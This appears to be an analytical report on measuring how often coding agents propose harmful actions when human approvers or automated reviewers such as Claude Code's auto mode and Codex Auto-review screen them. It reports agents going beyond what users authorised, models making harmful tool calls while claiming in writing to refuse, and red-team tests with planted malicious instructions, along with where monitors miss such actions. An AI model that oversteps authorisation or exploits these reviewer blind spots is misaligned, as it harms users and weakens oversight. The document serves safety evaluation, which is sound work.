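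Many interruptions happen before the agent has proposed anything harmful. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it was making changes beyond what they had asked for, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. As with plan review, when developers prevent harm this early, the log contains no harmful command.

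Agents also stop on their own. In Anthropic's sample, 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. If the agent asks in the chat whether to delete the server branches too, and the user answers no, the exchange has the same effect as a denial but leaves no permission decision in the log. It is uncertain how often this happens. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. But Baumann and colleagues found clarifying questions in only about 3% of turns, which was less often than people interrupted.

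Finally, people repair damage after it happens. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, with corrections, rejections or reports that something had failed. Most were surely complaints about code that didn't do what the user wanted. But if a user has the agent restore a file it shouldn't have deleted and thinks no more about it, no one will report an incident.

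Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, which use its models through a programming interface, also come largely from supervised work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. A model classified each call from its context, and checks showed that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares are probably lower. Even so, most of the available experience with agents may reflect the joint work of an agent and a person.

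Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among its own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than an approval rate, because inattention alone would be unlikely to double the success rate. It still doesn't measure p, because an agent can delete something important while completing its task.

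### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions under manual approval and auto mode, using data from May and June 2026 and only from accounts that had agreed to share it. A model graded the sessions for severity on a scale where 0 was a reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

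Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

It would be a mistake to read these as incident rates. They are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones. Then 63 manual sessions contained serious harm. The number for auto mode depends on how many of its sessions the systems flagged:

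| Auto mode sessions flagged | With serious harm (2.4%) | Compared with 63 under manual approval |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6 | About a tenth |
| 2,625 | 63 | The same |
| 5,000 | 120 | Nearly twice as many |

The published percentages are consistent with every row. The systems could easily flag the two kinds of session at different rates, for example because an agent that works longer takes more actions that might trigger a flag. Neither percentage includes harm in sessions the systems didn't flag.

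Users' choice of mode also skews the comparison, because in May and June they still had to switch to auto mode themselves.

Allow rules also complicate the comparison. Many commands in a Manual mode session can run under an allow rule, and about half of command-line users had such a rule by June. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules, including those for interpreters. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that no person saw. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the harmful actions users had approved by hand, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects human reviewers' mistakes.

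Using a model as the grader introduces errors. The grader may lack context, such as the fact that a database was only a test copy or that the user had already agreed the deletion with a colleague. It may also miss the same dangers as the automated reviewer, since both are language models. An action that both misjudged would run in auto mode and go uncounted, while the grader would catch more of the errors that only human reviewers make, which would make auto mode look safer than it is by comparison. But auto mode also lets the agent work for longer stretches, which gives each session more opportunities for harm and would make auto mode look worse.

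The gap appeared at every severity level and agrees with the experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the result is some evidence that auto mode lets through less serious harm than typical manual approval does. But neither 6.3% nor 2.4% can be used as the screened error rate in p(1 − c), and applying a correction factor to either would produce a meaningless number.

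### What a log would have to record

To estimate the raw error rate, a team would need a log with:

- every proposed action, including those that ran without a request, and the person, rule or mode that allowed it
- the full command, the user's instructions and the text of the prompt, so that someone can judge the action later
- the reason for each denial
- interruptions, and questions the agent asked before acting, together with what it was about to do
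- a link between repeated attempts at the same action, so that one misunderstanding doesn't look like several unrelated errors
- damage that came to light afterwards, traced back to the action that caused it
- a verdict on whether each action was harmful, for the denied actions and a random sample of all the others

Existing products can supply part of this. Anthropic's documented log fields separate temporary approvals from permanent ones, which helps show when a user stopped receiving a certain kind of request. Claude Code also has a tracing feature that links each user prompt to the actions that followed it and measures how long each action waited for a permission decision. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, tracing is off by default and, like the ordinary log, omits prompts and commands unless someone chooses to include them. Omitting them is sensible because a full log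 would collect private code and sometimes passwords.

Waiting time is useful mainly for finding careless approvals. Nobody can read a dense ten-line command in half a second, but a user who takes four minutes may have been studying the command or doing something else.

Many developers have no log of their agents' actions to review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited those actions, although 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky ones.

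Judging whether actions were harmful takes the most work, and most of that work has to go into actions that users approved. Suppose a team has 10,000 requests, of which users denied 300. The team reviews every denial and finds that 90 were harmful. It then reviews a random 500 of the 9,700 approvals and finds one harmful action, which suggests about 19 among all the approvals. The estimated catch rate is therefore about 82%, and the raw error rate for these requests is about 1.1%.

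But a single case in 500 gives a very imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from one harmful approval to about 108, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 45% to 99%. If the team examined 5,000 approvals and found ten harmful ones, the range would narrow to roughly 70% to 90%. The team would still have to take a separate sample of the actions that ran without an approval request.

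## Estimating what would have happened without the approval step

Companies testing self-driving cars had the same gap in their records. A test car carries an operator who takes over when something looks wrong, so its crash record reflects the car and the operator together. Waymo simulated what its cars would have done if nobody had taken over, and used the results to estimate the crashes its operators had prevented.

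### Waymo's simulated collisions

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) counts every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. It covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and 65,000 miles driven without one between January 2019 and September 2020.

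For each takeover, Waymo ran a simulation using the software version that the car had been running. The simulation started from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and calculated where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. If that path crossed the recorded path of another road user, a collision was possible but not certain, because the other person had been reacting to what the operator did.

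Suppose a car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps driving at the same speed. In the simulation the car goes on slowing, and the driver behind, who never had to brake in reality, runs into it. In such cases Waymo replaced the other driver's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and counted a contact only if the vehicles still touched.

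Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, and the simulations added 27 that takeovers had prevented. The paper's summary instead gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, because two of the actual collisions happened after an operator had taken over. The simulation indicated that these two would have been somewhat worse without the takeover, so Waymo listed them under their simulated outcomes. Dividing 29 by the total of 47 gives 62%, which slightly overestimates the share prevented because it includes the two collisions that happened.

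One of the 20 real contacts involved a driverless car. That leaves 19 in supervised driving, where operators prevented another 27, or 59% of the total of 46. If that is the catch rate, the correction factor is 2.4. Counting only real contacts gives 3.1 per million miles, but the software would have had about 7.5 without an operator. These rates don't measure the car's mistakes, since nearly all the events involved a traffic violation or other error by someone else.

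The operators also changed which kinds of collision appeared in the record.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Rear-end collisions make up 78% of the actual contacts but 34% of all 47 contacts, while angled collisions make up 6% of the actual contacts and 32% of the total. In 15 of the 16 rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and an operator waiting at a red light can do little to prevent that. Angled collisions usually began with another driver failing to yield, and an alert operator can often brake in time. Counting only the actual contacts would therefore make junctions seem like a minor problem.

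The record also made the remaining risk look milder. Eight contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated.

Counting takeovers instead of running simulations would have greatly overstated how many contacts the operators prevented. When Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeovers, it found no contact in more than 99.9% of cases. If that figure describes the same miles, operators took over more than 29,000 times, or about a thousand times for every contact they prevented. A larger share of denials of an agent's actions may prevent harm, but counting denials would still overstate the harm prevented.

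The share of takeovers that prevent a crash also depends on which takeovers a researcher studies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, cite an analysis by Song and colleagues that put the share at 68%. Song's team examined sequences of events leading to crashes, whereas Waymo analysed every takeover, including the many unrelated to safety. California required companies to report safety-related takeovers, but according to Chen and Shladover it defined them too loosely to get uniform reports.

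### From simulation to driverless miles

A simulation has to assume how other people would have behaved. In Waymo's one head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have reacted, so the simulated car hit the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. A last-second swerve would have avoided the collision. A simulation can also undercount collisions, because a distracted driver might have crashed where Waymo's model of an attentive driver braked in time.

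Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They used one fixed response for each situation, although real drivers vary. They mention assigning probabilities to different responses as a possible improvement. Waymo's models of human reactions are also proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to check the 27 prevented contacts.

Even if the simulation were perfect, 59% would not be a useful estimate for other reviewers. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only task was to watch the road and the car. A programmer who gets an approval request in the middle of other work is in a much worse position to catch an error.

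The 2020 paper covered too few driverless miles to test the estimate. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, 65,000 miles should produce about half a contact, and Waymo had one. A single contact over that distance is consistent with any rate from about 0.4 to 86 per million miles.

San Francisco later provided more driverless miles. Chen and Shladover calculated 15.7 crashes per million miles there for supervised cars, almost the same as the 15.5 for Uber's human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, while Cruise's had 58.6 under one permit and 63.9 under another. The supervised rate alone gave no indication of this fourfold difference between the companies.

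According to the paper, nobody files a crash report when a safety driver prevents a crash. But the data are too limited to conclude that safety drivers had been hiding Cruise's problems. The supervised rate pools several companies with systems at different stages, and the paper gives no separate figure for Cruise. The driverless rates come from only 14, 27 and 17 crashes.

Waymo has since shifted from simulated contacts to observed ones. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) explains that a company has to rely on supervised driving and simulation before it removes the operator. Afterward, it can increasingly use the cars' actual record instead. Waymo's data on its first million driverless miles contain 20 contacts, all of which happened on the road rather than in simulation.

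That rate is more than twice the 7.5 estimated from the 2019 data, but the simulations may still have been accurate, because the later cars ran newer software and Waymo was by then also operating in California.

The worst outcomes are the rarest, so estimating their rate takes the most driverless miles. Favaro and colleagues therefore recommend combining several sources of evidence, including tests of emergencies that the cars have seldom encountered on the road. They also warn that a good overall crash rate can hide an unacceptable risk in one situation.

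Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so the driverless rate is 82% lower. Interpreting that result requires no correction factor, although Chen and Shladover note that remote staff still monitor driverless cars.

The new record also shows that such an estimate can quickly go out of date. In the 2020 data, angled collisions were about as common as rear-end ones once the simulated contacts were included. Waymo's driverless cars have since been in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes and only 15 at intersections. Injury crashes are a narrower category than contacts, but better software probably explains part of the change.

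### Judging what reviewers denied

Denying an agent's action is like taking over from a self-driving car. If someone judges whether each denied action would have been harmful, we can count the harmful actions that the reviewer stopped.

The verdicts can be wrong because a command may look harmful when it isn't. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests and a set of simulated tools. The models used a tool in 17,791 of the 194,400 trials. Some of those calls only looked something up, and others alerted the compliance department to the request. A call could also have no effect, such as one to filter job candidates without any criteria.

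An agent's own description of its actions is also a poor basis for a verdict. In 8.57% of the trials where a model made a substantive call, it made a harmful one while refusing or objecting in writing, so a judge who read only the message would have recorded a refusal.

Using a model as the judge saves time but adds mistakes. In *Lumen-bench*, the judge's labels of whether a response was harmful matched a human's in 89% of 83 cases. Suppose a judge is wrong 11% of the time about harmful and harmless actions alike. If 90 of 300 denied actions were harmful, it would flag about 103 as harmful, which is close enough for many purposes. But it would also flag about 1,080 of 9,700 approved actions if only 18 were harmful, and almost all of those flags would be false alarms. A model that works well on denials may be useless on approvals unless a person checks the cases it flags.

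### Replaying a denied action

A team can find out what a denied command would have done by running it in an isolated copy of the system. For the branch deletion, that means copying the repository and the server that holds the shared branches, running the command, and checking which branches disappear. This kind of replay is especially useful for commands that run scripts. The copy must not contain working passwords for the real server, or the replay could cause the damage that the reviewer prevented.

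Replay can also show what the agent would have done next. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies it to tasks that agents failed in the simulated back office of an online shop. They repeat the recorded actions up to a chosen step and check that every response matches the original byte for byte. Then they replace the agent's next action with a different one and let the agent continue from there five times.

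They also run five continuations that begin with the original action, as a control, because agents sometimes do better on a second attempt without any help. In another team's dataset that they cite, 6.9% of failed tasks succeeded when run again. The difference between the two sets of continuations is the effect of the replacement.

For an approval step, one set of continuations could begin with the denied action carried out and the other with the denial. Comparing the damage in the two sets would give the harm that the denial prevented, including later consequences such as those of retries and corrections, which the correction factor misses. The second set would include damage from a worse second attempt, and the first would include later mistakes that a programmer's comment had prevented.

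Many real tasks would be hard to replay this way. Canale and Soulis kept only runs with fairly predictable outcomes, which excluded 40 of their 143 candidates. Their shop is a simulation in which the same action always has the same result. In a real company, colleagues edit files and web pages change, and a copy of the environment has no customers who might answer the agent's email.

A faithful copy has to reproduce more than files. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also includes the state of running processes, such as open connections and random number generators, and the history visible to the agent. The paper criticises earlier replay studies for not measuring how closely their replays matched the original runs. Without that measurement, a difference between two replays may come from a bad copy rather than the denial.

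Even a faithful replay shows only what an action does. Someone still has to decide whether the user would have authorised it.

### Sampling approved actions

Checking a random sample of approved actions gives an estimate of how many harmful ones reviewers let through, but the estimate is very imprecise if the sample contains only one or two harmful actions. Sampling suspicious actions more heavily makes the estimate more precise, provided that the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

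Gibbs and colleagues estimate what would have happened without the approval step by having an expert check every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, and a random share of the others.

Suppose software marks 300 of 9,700 approved actions as suspicious. A team checks all 300 and finds six harmful ones, then checks a random 5% of the other 9,400 and finds two more. Each of those two represents 20 actions, so the estimate is 6 + 2 × 20 = 46 harmful approvals. The team has checked only 770 actions, but 40 of the estimated 46 harmful approvals come from just two findings. If the random check had found one harmful action instead of two, the estimate would have been 26.

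The statistical guarantees also weaken when errors are rare. Gibbs and colleagues' main method is designed to keep the share of errors that escape checking, which is one minus the approval step's catch rate, at a chosen level. With a random check rate of 5%, the formula for how far the result may stray from that level includes a term of 20 divided by the number of errors. For 100 harmful actions, that term alone is 20 percentage points.

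Another version of the method limits errors as a share of all decisions, which corresponds to the screened error rate. For 10,000 decisions, the same term shrinks to 0.2 percentage points, but that may still be as large as the screened error rate itself. Gibbs and colleagues tested their main method on sets of chatbot responses in which 21% and 30% were unsafe, a much easier setting than a coding agent that rarely proposes anything harmful. They also assume that the expert is always right.

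A company can do such checks before it lets the AI act alone. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026), experts examine the answers that an AI system would release during a trial period. The system may then release answers without review only under rules whose error rate has been shown to be below a set limit. In a test on questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts evaluated more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, compared with a limit of 5%.

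The stricter the limit on the error rate, the more answers the experts must check. If they find no errors, 59 answers are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate of a single rule is below 5%, but showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Cho and Sun also assume that the AI doesn't change between the trial and its later use, so a new model would require a new trial.

### Counting errors in execution traces

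Execution traces are logs that record everything an agent did step by step, including actions it never asked permission for. Reading them can therefore uncover mistakes that would not show up in denials or incident reports.

Researchers now have large collections of agent logs. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions of coding agents working on public GitHub projects, including sessions in which the agent failed. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains records of 4.1 million runs of automated workflows that use agents. Its logs can show when an agent was refused a tool and when it changed its approach, so they may help establish how often agents retry after a refusal. But only about 560,000 of the log archives have any content, and Khelifi and colleagues describe the logs as partial observations. If failed runs are more or less likely to have a surviving log, error rates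 calculated from the logs will be biased.

Many of the mistakes in a trace are also harmless. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* counts two such mistakes in one session. The agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its own search had already found the right one. It later reported that a project lacked a setup step that was present in code it had inspected.

According to the study, its labels are provisional, and an error may have occurred earlier than it appears in the log. The study covers 163 sessions, about one in 3,900 of those in *AgentLogs*. Reading more would require either a lot of human work or a model whose own errors would affect the count.

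### Inserting test requests

All the methods so far rely on harmful actions that the agent happened to propose. A company could instead show its users harmless test requests in place of real ones, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. The share that users denied would estimate their catch rate.

Suppose users deny 60 of 100 test requests. The catch rate is then about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 50% to 70%. If a check of approved actions has found 20 harmful ones, the agent proposed about 50 harmful actions in total. The uncertainty in the catch rate alone makes any total from 40 to 67 plausible.

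This calculation assumes that the tests are as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes, but invented commands may be easier to spot. A team could make better tests by adapting harmful actions that the same agent proposed in the past, although it only knows about those that somebody noticed.

Frequent tests would also change the behavior they measure. If an agent proposes ten harmful actions in 10,000 requests and the company adds 50 tests, five out of six dangerous requests are tests. Users may become more careful because they expect tests. They may also assume that any alarming command is a test, and approve a real one. Showing a single test to each of many users avoids most of this, but it gives an average catch rate and reveals little about any one person.

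If a user denies a test request, the product should explain that it was a test and let the agent's real, harmless action proceed. Otherwise the agent might abandon a good approach because of a rejection that had nothing to do with its real action. The company should also record how often the same users deny ordinary requests.

Asking reviewers to find mistakes in old logs would be easier, but it measures a different skill from catching mistakes during a run. Canale and Soulis compared the two tasks using AI models as supervisors. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failed runs afterwards, when it could see the whole run and knew that it had failed. But it was the weakest of the five models tested on watching runs unfold and stepping in before an irreversible action. The gap might be smaller or larger for people.

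### Comparing two reviewers

If two reviewers judge the same requests, the overlap between their denials gives another estimate. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 10% of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about 10% of all the fish.

For approval requests, let the first reviewer catch n₁ harmful actions, the second n₂, and both of them m. The standard estimate of the total number of harmful actions is:

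N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

We can test the formula on Anthropic's experiment because we know the true number of dangerous commands, which was 1,053. People denied 143 of them. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer blocked 937, including 800 that people had approved. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
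| Person denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic did not publish a capture–recapture estimate, but its counts are enough to calculate one. The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. The true number was 1,053, so the estimate is 7% too low.

The estimated total seems accurate mostly because it includes the 943 commands that the two reviewers had already caught between them. The formula is meant to estimate how many commands both reviewers missed, and it gives 35 when the real number was 110. A team that relied on this estimate would have undercounted the missed commands by about two-thirds.

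The formula assumes that the reviewers' catches are independent, meaning that the automated reviewer is no more likely to block a command that a person denied than any other command. In the experiment, however, it blocked 96% of the commands that people denied and 88% of those they approved. If the catches had been independent, people would have denied about 16 of the commands that the automated reviewer allowed, instead of 6. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

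Some commands probably looked more dangerous than others to both reviewers, which would make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 obviously dangerous commands, of which the automated reviewer catches 90 and people catch 50, with 45 in common. There are also 100 subtly dangerous ones, of which the automated reviewer catches 50 and people catch 10, with 5 in common. The formula gives 100 for each group separately, but for the two groups combined it gives 140 × 60 / 50 = 168 instead of the true 200.

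Separate estimates for each type of command would therefore help, if each type had enough cases. They would not fully solve the problem, because commands of the same type also differ in how easy they are to spot. When two reviewers tend to notice the same things, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

False alarms push the estimate in the opposite direction. Every command in the table was dangerous, so every denial was correct. In ordinary use, people also deny some harmless requests, and an automated reviewer blocks different ones. If people had also denied 100 harmless requests and the automated reviewer had blocked 200 others, the formula would have given 243 × 1,137 / 137, or about 2,017 dangerous commands. Someone has to remove the false alarms before applying the formula.

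Both reviewers also have to judge the same requests without knowing each other's decisions. A company could arrange this by running its automated reviewer silently in the background while users approve actions by hand. Once someone had checked which denials were justified, the company would know three of the four inner numbers in the table. The fourth is the 110 dangerous commands that both reviewers allowed. These would be mixed in with thousands of harmless requests, so the company could check the formula's answer only by examining a random sample of the requests that both reviewers allowed.

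## What changes when products ask for fewer approvals

In 2026, the makers of coding agents began sending most approval requests to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or denies an agent's actions in place of a person. The resulting incident records still describe the agent and reviewer together, but the reviewer is now usually software.

### From an option to the default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company launched auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. At launch, Anthropic still advised using it in isolated environments.

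In late April OpenAI released Auto-review, which does the same job in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI wanted an alternative to asking people. Some users had switched to Full Access mode, where the computer enforces no limits on the agent. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", and some people were approving commands they didn't fully understand.

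Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. According to a user's guide by timwei (2026), *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, an update on 25 September extended it to every plan. Some sessions still start with manual approval, including, according to Anthropic's current documentation, those in organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law and those of people who had chosen manual approval as their default.

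On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change brought automated review to many people who don't program.

Codex also moved toward asking users for fewer approvals. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a version released on 7 August added a command-line option that hands approval decisions to Auto-review. On 20 August, OpenAI retired a policy meant for unfamiliar code, under which Codex asked before every command that changed anything, even if the sandbox already restricted it. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes that policy as a second layer of protection for security teams.

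### How an automated reviewer decides

Auto mode doesn't review file reads or edits to files inside the project, where version control can usually restore the old text. Narrow allow rules still apply, so the actions they cover skip review too. A model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews most other actions, including most shell commands.

The version of the classifier that Anthropic described in March had two stages. The first made a quick yes-or-no decision and blocked uncertain cases. The second rechecked whatever the first had flagged, reasoning step by step. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would have made the agent tiresome to use. Adding the second cut that to 0.4%, but on a set of real cases it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

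The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. One disadvantage is that the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. For instance, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the agent may have looked the job up or made it up.

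Anthropic's configuration guide gives the order in which the classifier now applies its rules. Some rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, block an action whatever the user wants. Others block an action unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for it. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server, but "force-push this branch" does. By the same reasoning, "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches that colleagues share.

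Codex's reviewer is a separate agent that receives information Anthropic's classifier doesn't, including tool outputs and the main agent's visible messages. It can also look up missing facts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as replacing the reviewer without changing the sandbox's limits. The reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise have needed a person's approval, and some requests still go to the user, such as those to control a desktop app.

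When either product denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Claude Code returns to manual approval after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex:

| What happened | Actions |
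|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have received 720 requests instead of three questions. OpenAI says the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox setup.

The table doesn't show how many of the 10,000 actions were harmful. All seven denials could have been false alarms, and some of the 713 approved actions or the 9,280 that nobody reviewed could have been harmful.

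### What the tests can show

Anthropic's first classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be roughly 8% to 30%.

All 52 were errors that someone had noticed, and those may be easier to catch than errors no one noticed. In Anthropic's later experiment, auto mode did better on the dangerous commands that people had denied (96%) than on those they had approved (88%). If the same pattern held among real mistakes, the first classifier would have missed more than 17% of them.

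In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic reported that it had not found a fix to the classifier's instructions whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

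The classifier did much better on synthetic cases, missing only 5.7% of 1,000 attempts to send data to outsiders. The real cases involved a different kind of harm, so the gap isn't due only to the test cases being synthetic, but it is a reason to be cautious about catch rates from synthetic tests.

OpenAI's main figures come from synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped, for example by transferring data unintentionally, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations to test with. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a company has to search about 520,000 actions to find 52 harmful ones, and someone has to recognise each of them. Synthetic cases are quick to produce, but the catch rate depends on which cases the testers thought of and how obvious they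 made them.

OpenAI's results depend a lot on which cases it tested. Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks with planted instructions in three categories, but 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block. On another set, Auto-review succeeded in 96.1% of cases, but it only had to reject some action during the run, which is easier than stopping a particular harmful one.

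OpenAI measured Auto-review's false alarms by running it on requests that OpenAI employees had approved. Auto-review allowed 99.1% of them. This method treats the employees' decisions as correct, so if an employee had carelessly approved a harmful action and Auto-review denied it, the denial would count as a false alarm.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the part of the test set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the classifier had previously missed, which is good evidence that it improved. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately malicious.

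Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tried 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions, ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with no reviewer, which would be two successes if each model faced all 720 attempts. The classifier had almost nothing to catch because the models themselves resisted almost every attempt.

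The same test was more informative about Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox and the reviewer together therefore stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

### One harmful proposal in 10,000

Suppose an agent's raw error rate is one harmful proposal per 10,000 actions. Over a million actions, it makes 100 harmful proposals, and how many of those are carried out depends on who reviews them.

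| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmful actions that run | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| Person like Anthropic's average tester | 13.6% | 86 | 1.16 |
| Nobody | 0% | 100 | 1 |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | 11 | 9.1 |

Removing the careful reviewer multiplies the harm by ten, while removing the average tester increases it by only 16%. Replacing the average tester with the automated reviewer cuts the harm by about seven-eighths.

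A small team would struggle to tell from experience which row it was in. If its agent takes 10,000 actions a month and its reviewer is careful, the team will have an incident about once every ten months, and it has a 55% chance of having none in the first six months. The team might then drop the approval step because it has seen no harm, and it should then expect about six incidents in the next six months.

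The automated reviewer caught 89% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. If it caught only 83%, as the first classifier did on real cases, 17 harmful actions would run instead of 11. This makes little difference for a careless user, since 17 is still far below 86. A careful user who switched to the automated reviewer would have 70% more incidents than before.

The catch rate also falls if some harmful actions never reach the automated reviewer. Auto mode allows edits to project files without review, whereas in Manual mode a person would have had to approve them. If a tenth of harmful actions bypass review, the overall catch rate drops from 89% to 80%, and 20 harmful actions run.

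Users can also overrule a denial. In Claude Code they can mark a denied action for another try, and in Codex they can approve one retry, which Auto-review also checks. Some of these overrides will be mistakes, and if they let through a fifth of the harmful actions the reviewer had correctly denied, the catch rate falls from 89% to 71%.

Automated review therefore screens errors out of an agent's record almost as thoroughly as a careful person does. A developer who counts the 11 incidents and concludes that the agent errs about once in 91,000 actions underestimates its raw error rate by a factor of nine.

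Counting denials would be even more misleading. If the reviewer also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's did in its March test, the log of a million actions contains about 4,000 needless denials and 89 justified ones. Treating every denial as a harmful proposal would overestimate the agent's raw error rate by a factor of about 41.

The payroll company Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its auto mode sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless denial (1 − 0.996^26). Someone would have to examine the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

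Automated review makes such an examination easier. Logs usually record a person's denial without a reason, while Claude Code displays the name of the rule that an action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", and an organisation can capture the full command. The company can also test its reviewer on the same known harmful actions after every update, whereas people would find the repetition tedious and soon learn the answers. Anthropic also found that auto mode's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

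A fault in an automated reviewer affects everyone who uses it. Human reviewers have different habits, so one may notice what others overlook. If a classifier wrongly treats "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, it will probably make the same mistake at many companies.

Updates and settings can change the catch rate too. Anthropic's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. Organisations can add their own exceptions, and an organisation that carelessly rewrites the list of blocked actions can lose all the built-in rules in that list. To compare its incidents in March and November, a team would need to know which reviewer and settings it used in each month.

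### From a good record to fewer approvals

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic suggested that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It based this on capability tests and on how people were using Claude Code, mostly with some supervision. A company that wanted to go further and relax approval because of a good record might reason like this:

1. Over many actions under human approval, the agent has done little harm.
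2. The agent therefore rarely proposes harmful actions.
3. It will propose them just as rarely when people approve less.
4. The screening that remains will stop enough of them.
5. Any additional harm will cost less than the time people save.

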